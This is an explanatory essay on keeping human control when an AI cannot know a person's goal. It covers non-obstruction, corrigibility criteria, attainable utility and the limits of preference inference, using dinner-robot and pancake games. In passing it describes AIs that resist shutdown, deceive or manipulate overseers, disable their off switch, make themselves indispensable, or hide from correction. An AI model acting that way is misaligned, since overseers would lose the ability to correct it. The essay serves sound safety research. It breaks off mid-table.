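# Preserving human control over outcomes when an AI cannot know the human's goal

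## A human with a private goal and an AI with one policy

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Much of it looks for ways to teach a system what people want. A narrower problem arises when the system must act before it knows what they want, or when it will never know. People may still get the result they want, as long as their own later moves can change what happens. Game theory gives an exact way to state this problem.

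A household robot starts on dinner at five o'clock. Its owner comes home at six and will want soup, a curry or a roast, but the robot does not know which and cannot reach the owner to ask. It could make soup straight away, or it could wash and chop the vegetables, which all three dishes need, and wait.

### The game

Game theorists draw such a situation as a tree. Each node is a point where one player moves, each branch is a possible move, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A node's history is the sequence of moves leading to it. Here the robot moves first. If it makes soup, the game ends with soup. If it prepares the vegetables, the owner names a dish, and then the robot cooks one of the three dishes, not necessarily the one the owner named.

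A payoff function gives each final outcome a number and represents a goal the human might have. Suppose an owner who wants soup values soup at 10, curry at 6 and a roast at 2. An owner who wants curry values them at 5, 10 and 5, and one who wants a roast values them at 0, 4 and 10. The owner has one of these payoff functions, and the robot cannot see which.

A policy specifies what a player does after every possible history. For example, the robot's policy could be to prepare the vegetables and then cook whatever dish the owner names. This policy is the same for every owner. It cannot depend on whether the owner secretly wants a roast, because the owner's wants are not part of any history, but it can depend on whether the owner has asked for one. A fixed policy can therefore respond to what the human does, even though it cannot depend directly on the human's goal.

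Formal work on human control has the same structure. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models an AI that acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The second action is a function of the first action and the observation. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise defines a policy as a set of rules that map what the AI can observe to what it decides, and represents the human's values as a separate variable that the AI does not see.

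An AI that makes guesses about its owner still follows one policy, because it computes those guesses from what it has observed. It will therefore treat two owners with different goals identically if they have behaved identically so far.

The human side needs one more object. The human policy function maps each goal the human might have to the way the human would act on it, mistakes included. Write $h(P)$ for the policy of a human with payoff function $P$, and $\pi$ for the AI's policy. The human's attainable utility for $P$ is then the expected payoff

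$$V_P(\pi) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid h(P), \pi)\, P(z),$$

where $z$ runs over the final outcomes. If the owner always names the dish they want, three robot policies give these values:

| Robot's policy | Owner wants soup | Owner wants curry | Owner wants a roast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make soup at five | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Prepare, then cook the dish the owner names | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare, then make soup whatever the owner says | 10 | 5 | 0 |

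The bottom row matches the top one, even though the owner now gets a turn. The turn doesn't help the owner if the robot ignores it. The outcome can follow the goal only if the human's move depends on the goal and the outcome depends on the move.

The human's mistakes affect attainable utility through $h$. Suppose an owner wants a roast, but one evening in four wrongly believes the oven is broken and asks for curry instead. Even though the robot still follows the middle policy, the owner's attainable utility falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

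### Why the AI may not know the goal

The simplest reason the AI cannot know the human's goal is that the goal is private. The human can talk about it, but talking is a move in the game, so the AI observes only the human's words and has to act on those. A sentence also covers far less than a payoff function, which ranks every outcome, including those nobody thought to mention. Soares and colleagues thought that as goals grow more complex, programmers become increasingly unlikely to specify them perfectly at the first attempt.

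Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a person's reward function from the choices the person makes. A reward function gives a payoff at every step, not only at the end. Even if the person is perfectly rational, more than one reward function can explain the same choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this problem among the unsolved foundational difficulties that the field shares with econometrics.

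*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for a standard model of choice. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\beta < 1$ be the weight on the next step's reward. Suppose we add $\Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. Each step adds back what the previous step subtracted, so the expected total changes only by $\Phi$ of the starting state, which no action can affect. Both reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour, and no amount of data can distinguish them. This is harmless while the world keeps working as before. But the added term depends on which states follow which actions, and an AI may well change that. Two reward functions that led to the same actions before the AI arrived can then lead to different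 ones.

People are not perfectly rational, which makes their goals much harder to infer from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$. They showed that even an observer who knows this behaviour in every state cannot rule out any reward function, because each one fits when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed behaviour.

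Many odd pairs of a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ also fit the person's behaviour. The person may have no preferences at all and a planner that produces the behaviour regardless. Or they may get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily collect it. Most awkwardly, if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, which describes someone who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. An owner who asks for a roast every Sunday may love roasts and choose well, or may detest them and reliably choose the worst dish on offer, and both accounts predict that the owner will ask for a roast next Sunday.

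A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second account, however absurd that account seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing two signs takes hardly any extra code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The pairs with no preferences or with a made-to-order reward are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build them from the behaviour itself. A pair that people would accept as reasonable needs much more detail. For example, it would have to include how far an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

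That last part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and the paper labels its conclusion a conjecture. The result also assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture, and it is the most damaging case. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, compares the problem with physics. If two theories of gravity always make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one an engineer uses. The choice of goal does matter, because an AI that serves the reversed goal will do the opposite of one that serves the original.

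Inference can still be useful. People work out what others want every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must do so with shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine given such assumptions can learn a lot. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. In route choice, it is fairly safe to assume that people are mostly trying to reach their destination. But the theorem rules out checking the assumptions against the behaviour, since the behaviour fits them whether or not they are true.

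A goal may also change, or may not have formed yet. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should obey. In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it changes him so that he rates every later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as they come in will therefore show him the theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob's original ratings favor never showing him the theories and his later ratings favor always showing them, so no policy is best by both.

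The evidence that some goals have not formed yet is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. This may show only that people report fixed values inaccurately, but it is at least as consistent with some of the values forming during the survey. The payoff function is an idealisation either way. The game can still represent an unformed goal as a set of payoff functions, one of which the human will settle on later. The Bob case is harder to accommodate because the AI's own moves influence which function the human settles on.

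Because of these difficulties, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a robot that neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goal. It has only a model of how people would act on each goal they might have, called a human policy function. In assistance games, by contrast, the AI learns about a payoff function that it shares with the human.

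### Correction, intention and effect

If the AI may have the goal wrong, people need to be able to step in. Soares and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they gave four criteria as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
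3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means that any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

They did not expect an AI to behave like this by default. An agent that maximises a payoff function will usually score higher on it if the agent keeps running and its function stays the same, so it has a reason to resist shutdown and repair. They also did not think that penalties for bad behaviour would help. An agent that expects its programmers to replace its goal still benefits if the programmers believe its current goal is right. A penalty for deception therefore gives it a reason to look for ways of shaping their beliefs that their definition of deception doesn't cover.

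In the dinner game, the first criterion keeps the outcome dependent on the owner's move, and the second keeps the move dependent on the owner's goal. If a robot persuades every owner to ask for soup and then makes it, the move no longer depends on the goal, even though the robot has obeyed every owner. The remaining two criteria preserve both dependencies over time.

The same paper separately lists five requirements for the utility function of an AI with a shutdown button. Later work often starts from this list, as Nayebi (2026) does, and it is easy to confuse with the four broader criteria. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements, and in 2023 Carey and Everitt reported that no algorithm yet satisfied all four criteria.

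The second criterion forbids an attempt, so it concerns what the AI is trying to do. Researchers use "aligned" in two senses, one about the AI's intentions and the other about its effects. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what people want it to do. Impact alignment means that the AI's actual effects are what people want. A robot that spends an hour making soup because it sincerely believes its owner loves soup is intent-aligned, but if the owner wanted a roast, it is not impact-aligned. A robot that makes curry every night because its manufacturer gets a commission on the spices is not intent-aligned, even on nights when the owner is delighted with the curry. Corrigibility differs from both. A robot that ruins every dinner but always lets its owner switch it off or reprogram it can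 be corrigible.

An AI can usefully be described by its intentions or by its effects. An AI that is trying to help will keep trying in situations no one foresaw, whereas a finding about effects holds only for the game in which it was derived. But Carey and Everitt point out that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test, since it requires no access to the AI's internals and no assumption about its design. Attainable utility measures effects, since it depends on what the AI's policy does to the outcome, whatever the AI's reasons.

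An AI that acts alone without knowing the goal does badly when judged by its effects. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem about regret, the difference between the reward the best policy for a goal would get and the reward the chosen policy gets. If any reward function with values between −1 and 1 might be the right one, then for every policy the AI could follow, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. But no human acts in that setting, so nothing that happens after the start can depend on what the human wants. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the owner who walks in at six and asks for a roast. With three dishes and a robot that listens, finding a good policy is easy. It is much less clear whether one policy can still leave the human able to reach whatever they turn out to want when there are many possible goals, the human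 makes mistakes, and some of the AI's early moves cannot be undone.

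## When one policy can serve many goals

In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition for an AI that has to leave many goals within the human's reach. Take a set $S$ of payoff functions the human might have. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to $S$ if switching it on does not lower the human's attainable utility for any of them:

$$\forall P \in S:\quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI}).$$

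Turner's $\mathrm{pol}$ is the human policy function, written $h$ in the dinner example, and $\pi^{AI}$ is the AI's policy. The left side is the human's expected payoff for goal $P$ with the AI on, and the right side is the expected payoff with it off. The human follows $\mathrm{pol}(P)$ in both cases, so someone who is bad at pursuing a goal is bad at it on both sides of the inequality. From here on, $V_P(\text{on})$ and $V_P(\text{off})$ denote these two payoffs.

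The condition applies to each goal separately, so a large gain on one goal cannot make up for a loss on another. It concerns only effects, so the AI does not need a payoff function or a model of the human. Turner noted that the same definition applies to simple tools and even to hiring decisions. The drawback is that a well-meaning AI would count as obstructive if activating it set off a nuclear bomb by a freak accident.

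Turner added that the inequality can allow a small loss $\epsilon$, since otherwise trivial losses would disqualify every AI. Turner also said that the payoffs should cover a reasonable period, such as a year, and that $S$ should leave out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which any AI would obstruct.

Nobody can write down $\mathrm{pol}$ for a real person, and Turner meant the condition as a way to think about AI systems, not as a rule for an AI to compute. Later work does give the AI a rough version of $\mathrm{pol}$. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), for example, uses assumptions about how rational each person is and how each expects the others to behave.

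### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner illustrated the condition with a small game. A human decides whether to switch on an AI. If it stays off, the human chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends.

Turner's game has no numbers, so suppose there are three possible humans. The pancake lover values pancakes, donuts and dogs at 10, 6 and 2, the donut lover at 0, 10 and 4, and the dog lover at 0, 4 and 10. Their attainable utilities are then:

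| Situation | Pancake lover | Donut lover | Dog lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, human picks donuts or dogs | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| AI on, AI picks pancakes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AI on, AI picks donuts | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| AI on, AI picks dogs | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| AI on, AI offers all three and the human picks | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the AI's three choices obstructs at least one of the three humans. Donuts come closest to obstructing nobody, since the pancake lover would have settled for donuts anyway and only the dog lover loses. For each human, at least one choice does no harm, so the task would be easy if the AI knew the goal, but an AI that doesn't know it cannot succeed as long as it picks the outcome by itself.

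In the bottom row, the AI makes all three options available and lets the human choose. It follows the same policy for every human and never learns what they wanted, yet everyone gets 10. Compared with having the AI switched off, only the pancake lover is better off, but nobody is worse off.

The bottom row is one case of a general rule. If the human always picks the best available option, and the AI keeps every outcome the human could have reached alone still reachable with no added penalty, then the AI is non-obstructive for every payoff function. This is because adding options never makes the best one worse. The rule depends on the human choosing well, and extra options can hurt someone who is confused by them.

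### How the goal gets into the outcome

Once the AI is on, the outcome depends on the AI's policy, the human's moves and chance. Of these only the human's moves vary with the goal. If the human's moves make no difference to the outcome, then every human faces the same probabilities $q(z)$ over outcomes $z$, and a human with goal $P$ gets

$$V_P(\text{on}) = \sum_z q(z)\,P(z).$$

To be non-obstructive, the AI needs a single $q$ that is good enough for every goal in $S$. In the pancakes game no such $q$ exists, even if the AI can choose at random. The donut lover can get 10 without the AI, so $q$ would have to put all its weight on donuts. For the same reason, the dog lover needs all the weight on dogs.

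The human therefore needs a move that affects the outcome. It can come after the AI's moves, as when the human picks from the menu. It can also come earlier if the AI's later moves respond to it, as when the dinner robot cooks whatever dish the owner names.

Mutual information gives a measure of how much the outcome depends on the goal. Let the goal be drawn at random and let $Z$ be the outcome. Then

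$$I(P;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid P),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and $H(Z \mid P)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average once the goal is known. The difference is also how much someone who saw only the outcome would learn about the goal.

Suppose the three goals are equally likely. When the AI alone picks, the outcome is the same for everyone, or drawn from the same distribution for everyone, so the mutual information is 0 bits. When the human picks last from the full menu, each goal leads to a different outcome, and the mutual information is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. With the AI off, the pancake lover and the donut lover both choose donuts, so donuts occur two times in three and dogs one time in three, and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

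Turner observed that switching on the AI in his original game destroys all mutual information between the future and the human's preferences. Whether that matters depends on $S$. If $S$ doesn't include the dog lover, an AI that always picks donuts gives the other two 6 and 10, exactly what they would have had without it, so it is non-obstructive at 0 bits. The same is true of an AI that always brings about one outcome that is good enough under every goal in $S$. Non-obstruction requires some mutual information whenever no single distribution over outcomes gives every goal in $S$ at least its value with the AI off. Two goals are enough for this if they conflict and the human could have fully satisfied either one alone.

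Turner hoped for general impossibility results along these lines, and suggested that for at least a few goals, a change of goal would have to change what the human does, because the outcome cannot carry more information about the goal than the human's moves do. Suppose the AI offers pancakes, lets the human say yes or no, and makes donuts if the human refuses. One answer carries at most 1 bit, which is too little to distinguish three equally likely goals. The payoffs are 10, 10 and 4, with the 4 going to the dog lover, who can refuse pancakes but has no way to ask for dogs.

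But mutual information is not sufficient. An AI could ask the human's goal, get an honest answer and then deliver the worst outcome for that goal. The pancake lover gets dogs, and the other two get pancakes. The payoffs are 2, 0 and 0, the lowest possible for each. The outcome still carries 0.92 bits about the goal, the same as with the AI off.

Mutual information measures how strongly the outcome depends on the human's goal, but not whether that dependence benefits the human. An AI could reach the full 1.58 bits while mixing up the orders, so that the pancake lover gets dogs, the donut lover gets pancakes and the dog lover gets donuts. Each goal still has its own outcome, but the payoffs are 2, 0 and 4.

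The two unhelpful AIs differ once the human knows how they work. With the AI that mixes up orders, a pancake lover can claim to love donuts, a donut lover can claim to love dogs, and a dog lover can claim to love pancakes. All three then get 10, so the same AI policy obstructs everyone or nobody, depending on what the human understands. With the AI that picks the worst outcome, lying helps all three, but only the pancake lover and the dog lover can get 10. Donuts are nobody's worst outcome, so no answer produces them, and the donut lover can get at most 4, from dogs, compared with 10 when the AI is off. How much of the goal a particular human gets into the outcome can therefore differ from how much the game would let some human get in. Information theorists call the latter the channel capacity, and some proposals for protecting human options maximise it.

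### Attainable utility as a curve over goals

Turner also graphed the human's attainable utility against possible goals, with one curve for when the AI is off and another for when it is on. Non-obstruction means that the "on" curve does not drop below the "off" curve for any goal in $S$.

Each point on the curve assumes that the human has that particular goal and is trying to achieve it. The "off" values of 6, 10 and 10 in the pancakes game come from different choices by different possible humans, not from one compromise outcome that everybody finds tolerable. Turner drew the "off" curve as fairly flat because people can do reasonably well at a wide range of things when they try.

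An AI that maximises the number of paperclips turns this flat curve into a spike. Attainable utility becomes extremely high for someone who wants paperclips and falls to near zero for almost every other goal. Turner contrasts this with an AI that is especially good at helping people paint things blue, gives them some extra resources for most other projects, and prevents torture. Its curve peaks at blue paint, drops steeply at torture, and lies somewhat above the "off" curve elsewhere. Most people would want torture obstructed, and this AI is non-obstructive with respect to any set of ordinary goals that leaves it out.

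Turner suspected that most policies that maximise a reward produce spikes. If so, the AI's designers have to put the spike in exactly the right place, which is hard when they don't know the human's goal. He had no proof of this for AI in general. The shape of the curve also depends on the human, since people far more capable than the paperclip maximiser would hardly be affected by it.

If human power is the weighted average height of the curve over the goals in $S$, then a non-obstructive AI cannot reduce it under any weighting. We can conclude that an AI is non-obstructive only if power does not fall under any weighting, including those that put all the weight on a single goal. Under a fixed weighting, the average can rise even when the AI serves one goal worse. Suppose the AI offers the full menu but its dogs arrive late, so the dog lover values them at 9. With equal weights, human power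 rises from 8.67 to 9.67, but the AI still obstructs the dog lover unless $\epsilon$ is at least 1.

Turner gave names to the ways an AI's policy can affect a single goal $P$:

| Effect on goal $P$ | Condition | Example from the pancakes game |
|---|---|---|
| Maximally aligned | No other AI policy gives a higher $V_P(\text{on})$ | AI picks donuts, for the donut lover (10) |
| Aligned | $V_P(\text{on}) > V_P(\text{off})$ | AI picks pancakes, for the pancake lover (10 against 6) |
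| Non-obstructive | $V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off})$ | AI picks donuts, for the pancake lover (6 against 6) |
| Unaligned | $V_P(\text{on}) < V_P(\text{off})$ | AI picks donuts, for the dog lover (4 against 10) |
| Maximally unaligned | No other AI policy gives a lower $V_P(\text{on})$ | AI picks pancakes, for the dog lover (0) |

"Aligned" here describes the AI's effects, not its intentions. The table's top and bottom rows compare the AI with other possible AIs, while the middle rows compare it with having no AI, so the rows aren't strictly ordered. For example, an AI that picks donuts is maximally aligned with the donut lover but not aligned, because the donut lover already had 10 without the AI. For someone whose goal is that nobody ever activates an AI, every policy is maximally aligned, maximally unaligned and obstructive at the same time.

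Non-obstruction, one of the middle rows, is a very weak requirement. It only rules out making the human worse off, so an AI that does nothing useful can satisfy it.

### Telling the AI the goal

Much more than non-obstruction is possible in theory. Turner described a way to make a single policy maximally aligned with every goal in $S$. On each turn, the human makes an ordinary move and reports a goal from $S$. The game state records both, so the AI's policy can respond to the report. The AI then takes the best action for the reported goal, given how a human with that goal will act.

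In the pancakes game this policy gives 10, 10 and 10, even though the AI makes the last move. The human only has to say what they want, and the AI has to act on it.

The human's report can be short, since picking one goal from a million takes only about 20 bits, less than a short sentence. The harder requirements are that the human knows which goal to report and reports it honestly, that someone has put that goal on the list, and that the AI knows the best way to pursue each goal on the list. An AI that only offers a menu of options doesn't need that knowledge, but the human then has to choose, which is harder when the options are complicated plans.

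Turner expected a practical trade-off between how strongly an AI is aligned with each goal and how many goals it avoids obstructing. A policy that serves every reported goal will also serve vile ones. Leaving vile goals out of $S$ would reduce misuse, but he thought an AI that discriminates in this way would probably be hard to build. He also worried more about accidents than misuse.

Because the human reports on every turn, the AI can switch goals as soon as the report changes. An AI that asked only once and stuck to the answer would do equally well for a human whose goal never changed, but much worse for one whose goal did.

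### When the human speaks too late

The reporting scheme cannot restore an option that is already gone. If the dinner robot has already made soup when its owner comes home, reporting a wish for a roast won't help, however clear the report is.

No AI can keep every outcome open. For any outcome $z$, there is a payoff function that gives 1 to $z$ and 0 to everything else. Its attainable utility is the probability that the human reaches $z$ when trying to. If the human could have reached $z$ without the AI and the AI makes it unreachable, the AI obstructs that goal. An AI that is non-obstructive for all payoff functions can therefore never permanently close off any outcome the human could have reached. The robot that chops the vegetables fails this standard, because chopping can't be undone and an owner could have wanted the carrots whole.

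Turner accepted that every irreversible action makes some goal unachievable, but pointed out that it need not interfere with most meaningful goals. Chopping the carrots is irreversible, but it helps whether the goal is soup, curry or a roast. It matters which goals in $S$ lose attainable utility and by how much. Counting irreversible actions would not distinguish chopping the carrots from finishing the soup, which rules out using them in the curry or the roast.

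An AI can take such losses into account without knowing which goal is the real one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts an earlier penalty called attainable utility preservation. Take $k$ auxiliary functions $u^{(i)}$, each of which scores the state of the world between 0 and 1. Let $b$ be the AI's beliefs about the state before an action and $b'$ its beliefs afterwards. The penalty is

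$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[u^{(i)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[u^{(i)}\big]\,\right|.$$

For example, one of the functions might score whether the off switch still works. In the pancakes game, the auxiliary functions could be the three humans' attainable utilities divided by 10, compared with their values when the AI is off. The penalty is then (0.4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.8 for picking pancakes for everyone and 0.6/3 = 0.2 for picking donuts. Offering the full menu is also penalised, by 0.4/3, or about 0.13, although it only helps. Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalises a gain in attainable utility as much as a loss, whereas non-obstruction forbids only losses. The penalty is therefore more conservative, and an AI that only minimised it would not serve pancakes.

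Turner noted that, strictly speaking, non-obstruction should hold for as long as the AI is on, not just at the moment of activation. Suppose the AI offers the full menu, accepts one order and then refuses all changes. Measured at activation, this policy gives a human who sticks to one goal 10, whichever goal it is. But just after an order for pancakes, the three goals are worth 10, 0 and 0 if the AI carries on, whereas they would be worth 6, 10 and 10 if the human could switch it off and go back to choosing between donuts and dogs. The policy therefore obstructs anyone who ordered by mistake or has since decided that they would prefer a dog.

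The later checks cannot replace the one at the start. Suppose an AI drives away all the dogs in its first minute. Switching it off afterwards doesn't bring them back, so the "off" value is then as low as the "on" value for the dog lover, and the AI passes the later checks. The loss shows up only in a comparison made before activation. A human who wants to keep control over a long game needs the inequality to hold at the start and at each later point where a change of mind could matter.

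Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutting the AI down, both under the human's present utility function and under each of a list of alternatives the human might adopt, with the human's behaviour changing to match. Their example of a policy that fails is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. It has worked out what the user really values, so it still shuts down whenever shutdown would be better for the user. The result is fine by the user's present values, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would give them a utility of −1, while shutdown would give them 0.

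### An AI can be corrigible and still be in the way

Letting people correct an AI is an obvious way to make it non-obstructive. Suppose the AI in the pancakes game sets out to make pancakes whoever the human is, but the human can stop it in time and go back to choosing between donuts and dogs. The pancake lover lets it continue, and the other two stop it. Each of the three gets 10, even though the AI doesn't know which of them it is dealing with.

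This depends on how much time and trouble it takes to correct the AI. If stopping it takes one point's worth, the payoffs become 10, 9 and 9, and the AI obstructs the donut lover and the dog lover. Turner thought an AI isn't corrigible enough if merely switching it on forces people to give up a lot to get what they wanted.

Speed is a more serious problem. Turner used "corrigible" for an AI that lets people change its policy and does not manipulate them. An AI could meet that description and still finish the pancakes before anyone reached the button. It wouldn't have resisted, deceived anyone or hidden the button, and it would have stopped if someone had pressed it, but the payoffs would still be 10, 0 and 0. In this case corrigibility does not produce non-obstruction, and making the AI more obedient wouldn't help.

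An AI can also be non-obstructive without being corrigible. Turner imagined an AI that hides, replaces the small amount of energy it uses, and destroys itself once people have built a better one. Nobody can correct it because nobody can find it, but people can do exactly what they could have done without it, and the payoffs in the pancakes game stay at 6, 10 and 10. An AI that gave people a great deal of useful help and then left them to run their own affairs would not be corrigible either if it refused all modification, but Turner thought it would be odd to criticize it for that.

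Manipulation also shows that an AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible. If an AI helps people choose shoes and everyone ends up with blue ones, whatever they originally wanted, then it has probably manipulated them. Their choice no longer depends on their goal, so the mutual information between the goal and the shoes is zero. Most of them are worse off, and non-obstruction rules that out without a definition of manipulation. But if the blue shoes happened to be at least as good for each customer as what they would have bought alone, the same AI would be non-obstructive, even though it would still have manipulated everybody and would not be corrigible.

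Nayebi proves a related result, that neither corrigibility nor net benefit guarantees the other. Net benefit means that the human's expected payoff is at least zero. In his first example, the assistant's proposed action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. The assistant tells the truth and waits for permission, but the overseer approves everything, so the payoff is −2. In his other example, the action is worth a small positive amount $\varepsilon$ and shutdown is worth 0. The assistant disables its off switch and acts, so the human benefits but loses all control.

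Unlike net benefit, which concerns one payoff function, non-obstruction concerns a set of them. This matters in the second example. Suppose the human might instead have a goal for which the same action is worth $-\varepsilon$, and that without the assistant the payoff would have been 0 for either goal. The assistant that disables its switch obstructs the alternative goal. If the assistant waited instead, and the overseer approved the action only when it suited their goal, the assistant would obstruct neither goal.

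Turner concluded that people want corrigibility mainly because it tends to produce non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt later proved a tighter connection for shutdown, under conditions on how attentive the human remains. On Turner's account, corrigibility is worth having even as only a means, because the theory takes as given a curve of attainable utility that is unknown in practice. People can't check in advance that an AI leaves a wide range of goals unharmed, but being able to correct it gives them some protection if they have misjudged the curve.

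That argument may still understate the value of corrigibility. If an AI is slow enough for people to keep correcting it, they can undo its damage and also change it until it is useful to them, because each correction carries a little more of their goal into its later behaviour. An AI that hides and does nothing is always non-obstructive, but it never helps anyone.

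## What the condition depends on: the baseline, the set of goals and the human's skill

To apply the inequality $V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off})$, we have to decide what would happen if the AI stayed off, which goals belong in $S$, and how well the human pursues each of them. Whether an AI satisfies the inequality can depend on these choices. Turner's proposal drew objections on all three points, mostly in the online discussion that followed.

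### What would happen without the AI

If a hostile AI is going to kill everyone in six weeks, almost every goal turns out equally badly over a year whether or not we switch on a second AI. The second AI is non-obstructive even if it kills everyone first, because it leaves no goal in $S$ worse off. Conversely, a well-meaning AI counts as obstructive, however good its design, if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb by a freak accident.

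Turner answered that the definition depends on an AI's actual effects, not its intentions. Both verdicts are correct in that sense. The second AI made no difference to anyone's goals, and anyone who knew about the bomb should leave the friendly AI off. He also described a version based on intent, in which the AI tries not to lower attainable utility. That version classifies the two cases as most people would, but applying it requires knowing what the AI is trying to do.

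One commenter raised the case of a human who, when an AI fails to start, tries again with a similar one. "Off" then leads to nearly the same future as "on", after a short delay, so the two curves almost coincide. For example, a dog lover might try copies of the AI that makes pancakes for everyone, without knowing what it does, until one starts. The dog lover gets 0 whether or not the first copy works, so the AI passes, even though the dog lover would have had 10 with no AI at all.

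The commenter added that if the second copy fails, the human tries a third, and so on until the human gives up. After several hundred failures, only people who really like rebooting AIs would still be trying, so the AI would end up catering to them. The commenter admitted that this might be complete nonsense, but the first step alone makes the condition empty.

Turner replied that "off" should be reasonably read as what the designers could achieve if they pursued the goal themselves, without using another such AI. To exclude disasters that are coming anyway, he suggested giving the designers a limited time, such as a month. An AI that kills everyone in the first week would then fail the condition, because people could have used the other three weeks. But a short window also misses slow damage. An AI that ruins farmland over ten years may do no measurable harm in a month.

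A series of AIs can also do slow damage. Turner imagined companies deploying one AI after another to make people click on advertisements, each lowering people's attainable utility a little. After enough of them, life is bad with or without the next AI, and a weak but friendly AI that barely helps counts as non-obstructive, even though it might have helped far more in the original world. The small loss $\epsilon$ that Turner allows can add to the problem. If each AI may lower people's attainable utility by 1 per cent, a hundred AIs that each meet the condition can leave people with $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of what they started with.

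Turner therefore proposed comparing an AI with a fixed state of affairs, such as the early 21st century. Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone could cleanly define a world in which no powerful optimiser ever appears, because humans might become one by gradually improving themselves and their connections to each other. He argued that if designers want an AI to beat some moderate level of human ability, they should state that level directly.

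Carey and Everitt use a fixed level as the baseline, calling a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero, the value of a neutral outcome. This loses no generality, because anyone can shift a utility function until zero marks the level they require. The murderous AI fails this test whatever else was going to happen, and the regress cannot start because nobody has to imagine the AI failing to boot. But a fixed level can be too strict in a bad situation. An AI that halves the damage from an unavoidable disaster may still leave people below neutral and so fail the test, even though it is non-obstructive and everyone would want it switched on.

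Having the AI off can also affect the human differently before and after activation. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If a hospital has come to rely on an AI for every prescription, switching it off would hurt patients, so the AI looks good by comparison. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that shutting the AI down not leave the human below the neutral level.

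### Which goals may not lose

Non-obstruction protects only the goals in $S$, so a designer who doesn't know the human's goal has a reason to make $S$ broad. But adding a goal can only make non-obstruction harder to achieve. Heitzig and Potham represent each goal as the set of world states in which it counts as attained. The set of possible goals must meet a coverage requirement, which they describe as a very weak form of goal-agnosticism, and they suggest filling the set with the generic human goals that large language models encode. A robot built this way would need statistics about people in general, but no data on what a particular person might want.

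Collman's main objection was to the rule that no goal in $S$ may lose. He argued that the "off" curve is probably uneven already. People expect to become very good at reshaping the world, but if they aim at the wrong target, they will serve a few goals extremely well and the rest badly. His example was a world that mistakenly locks in the utopia of a 1980s hairstyle enthusiast. If that enthusiast's goal is in $S$, a non-obstructive AI must keep it at least as attainable as it would have been without the AI, even if giving up a little of it would help everyone else enormously.

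Collman also gave a smaller case with two goals that look the same to the human for now. Suppose someone planning a garden may turn out to want either vegetables or a place for their children to play, but would currently plant vegetables in every bed either way. The AI knows that a small lawn would reduce the harvest by only 1 per cent. If it points this out, the owner will leave room for the lawn, just in case.

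| What happens | Owner wants vegetables | Owner wants a place to play | Average | Non-obstructive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, owner plants every bed | 10 | 4 | 7 | Baseline |
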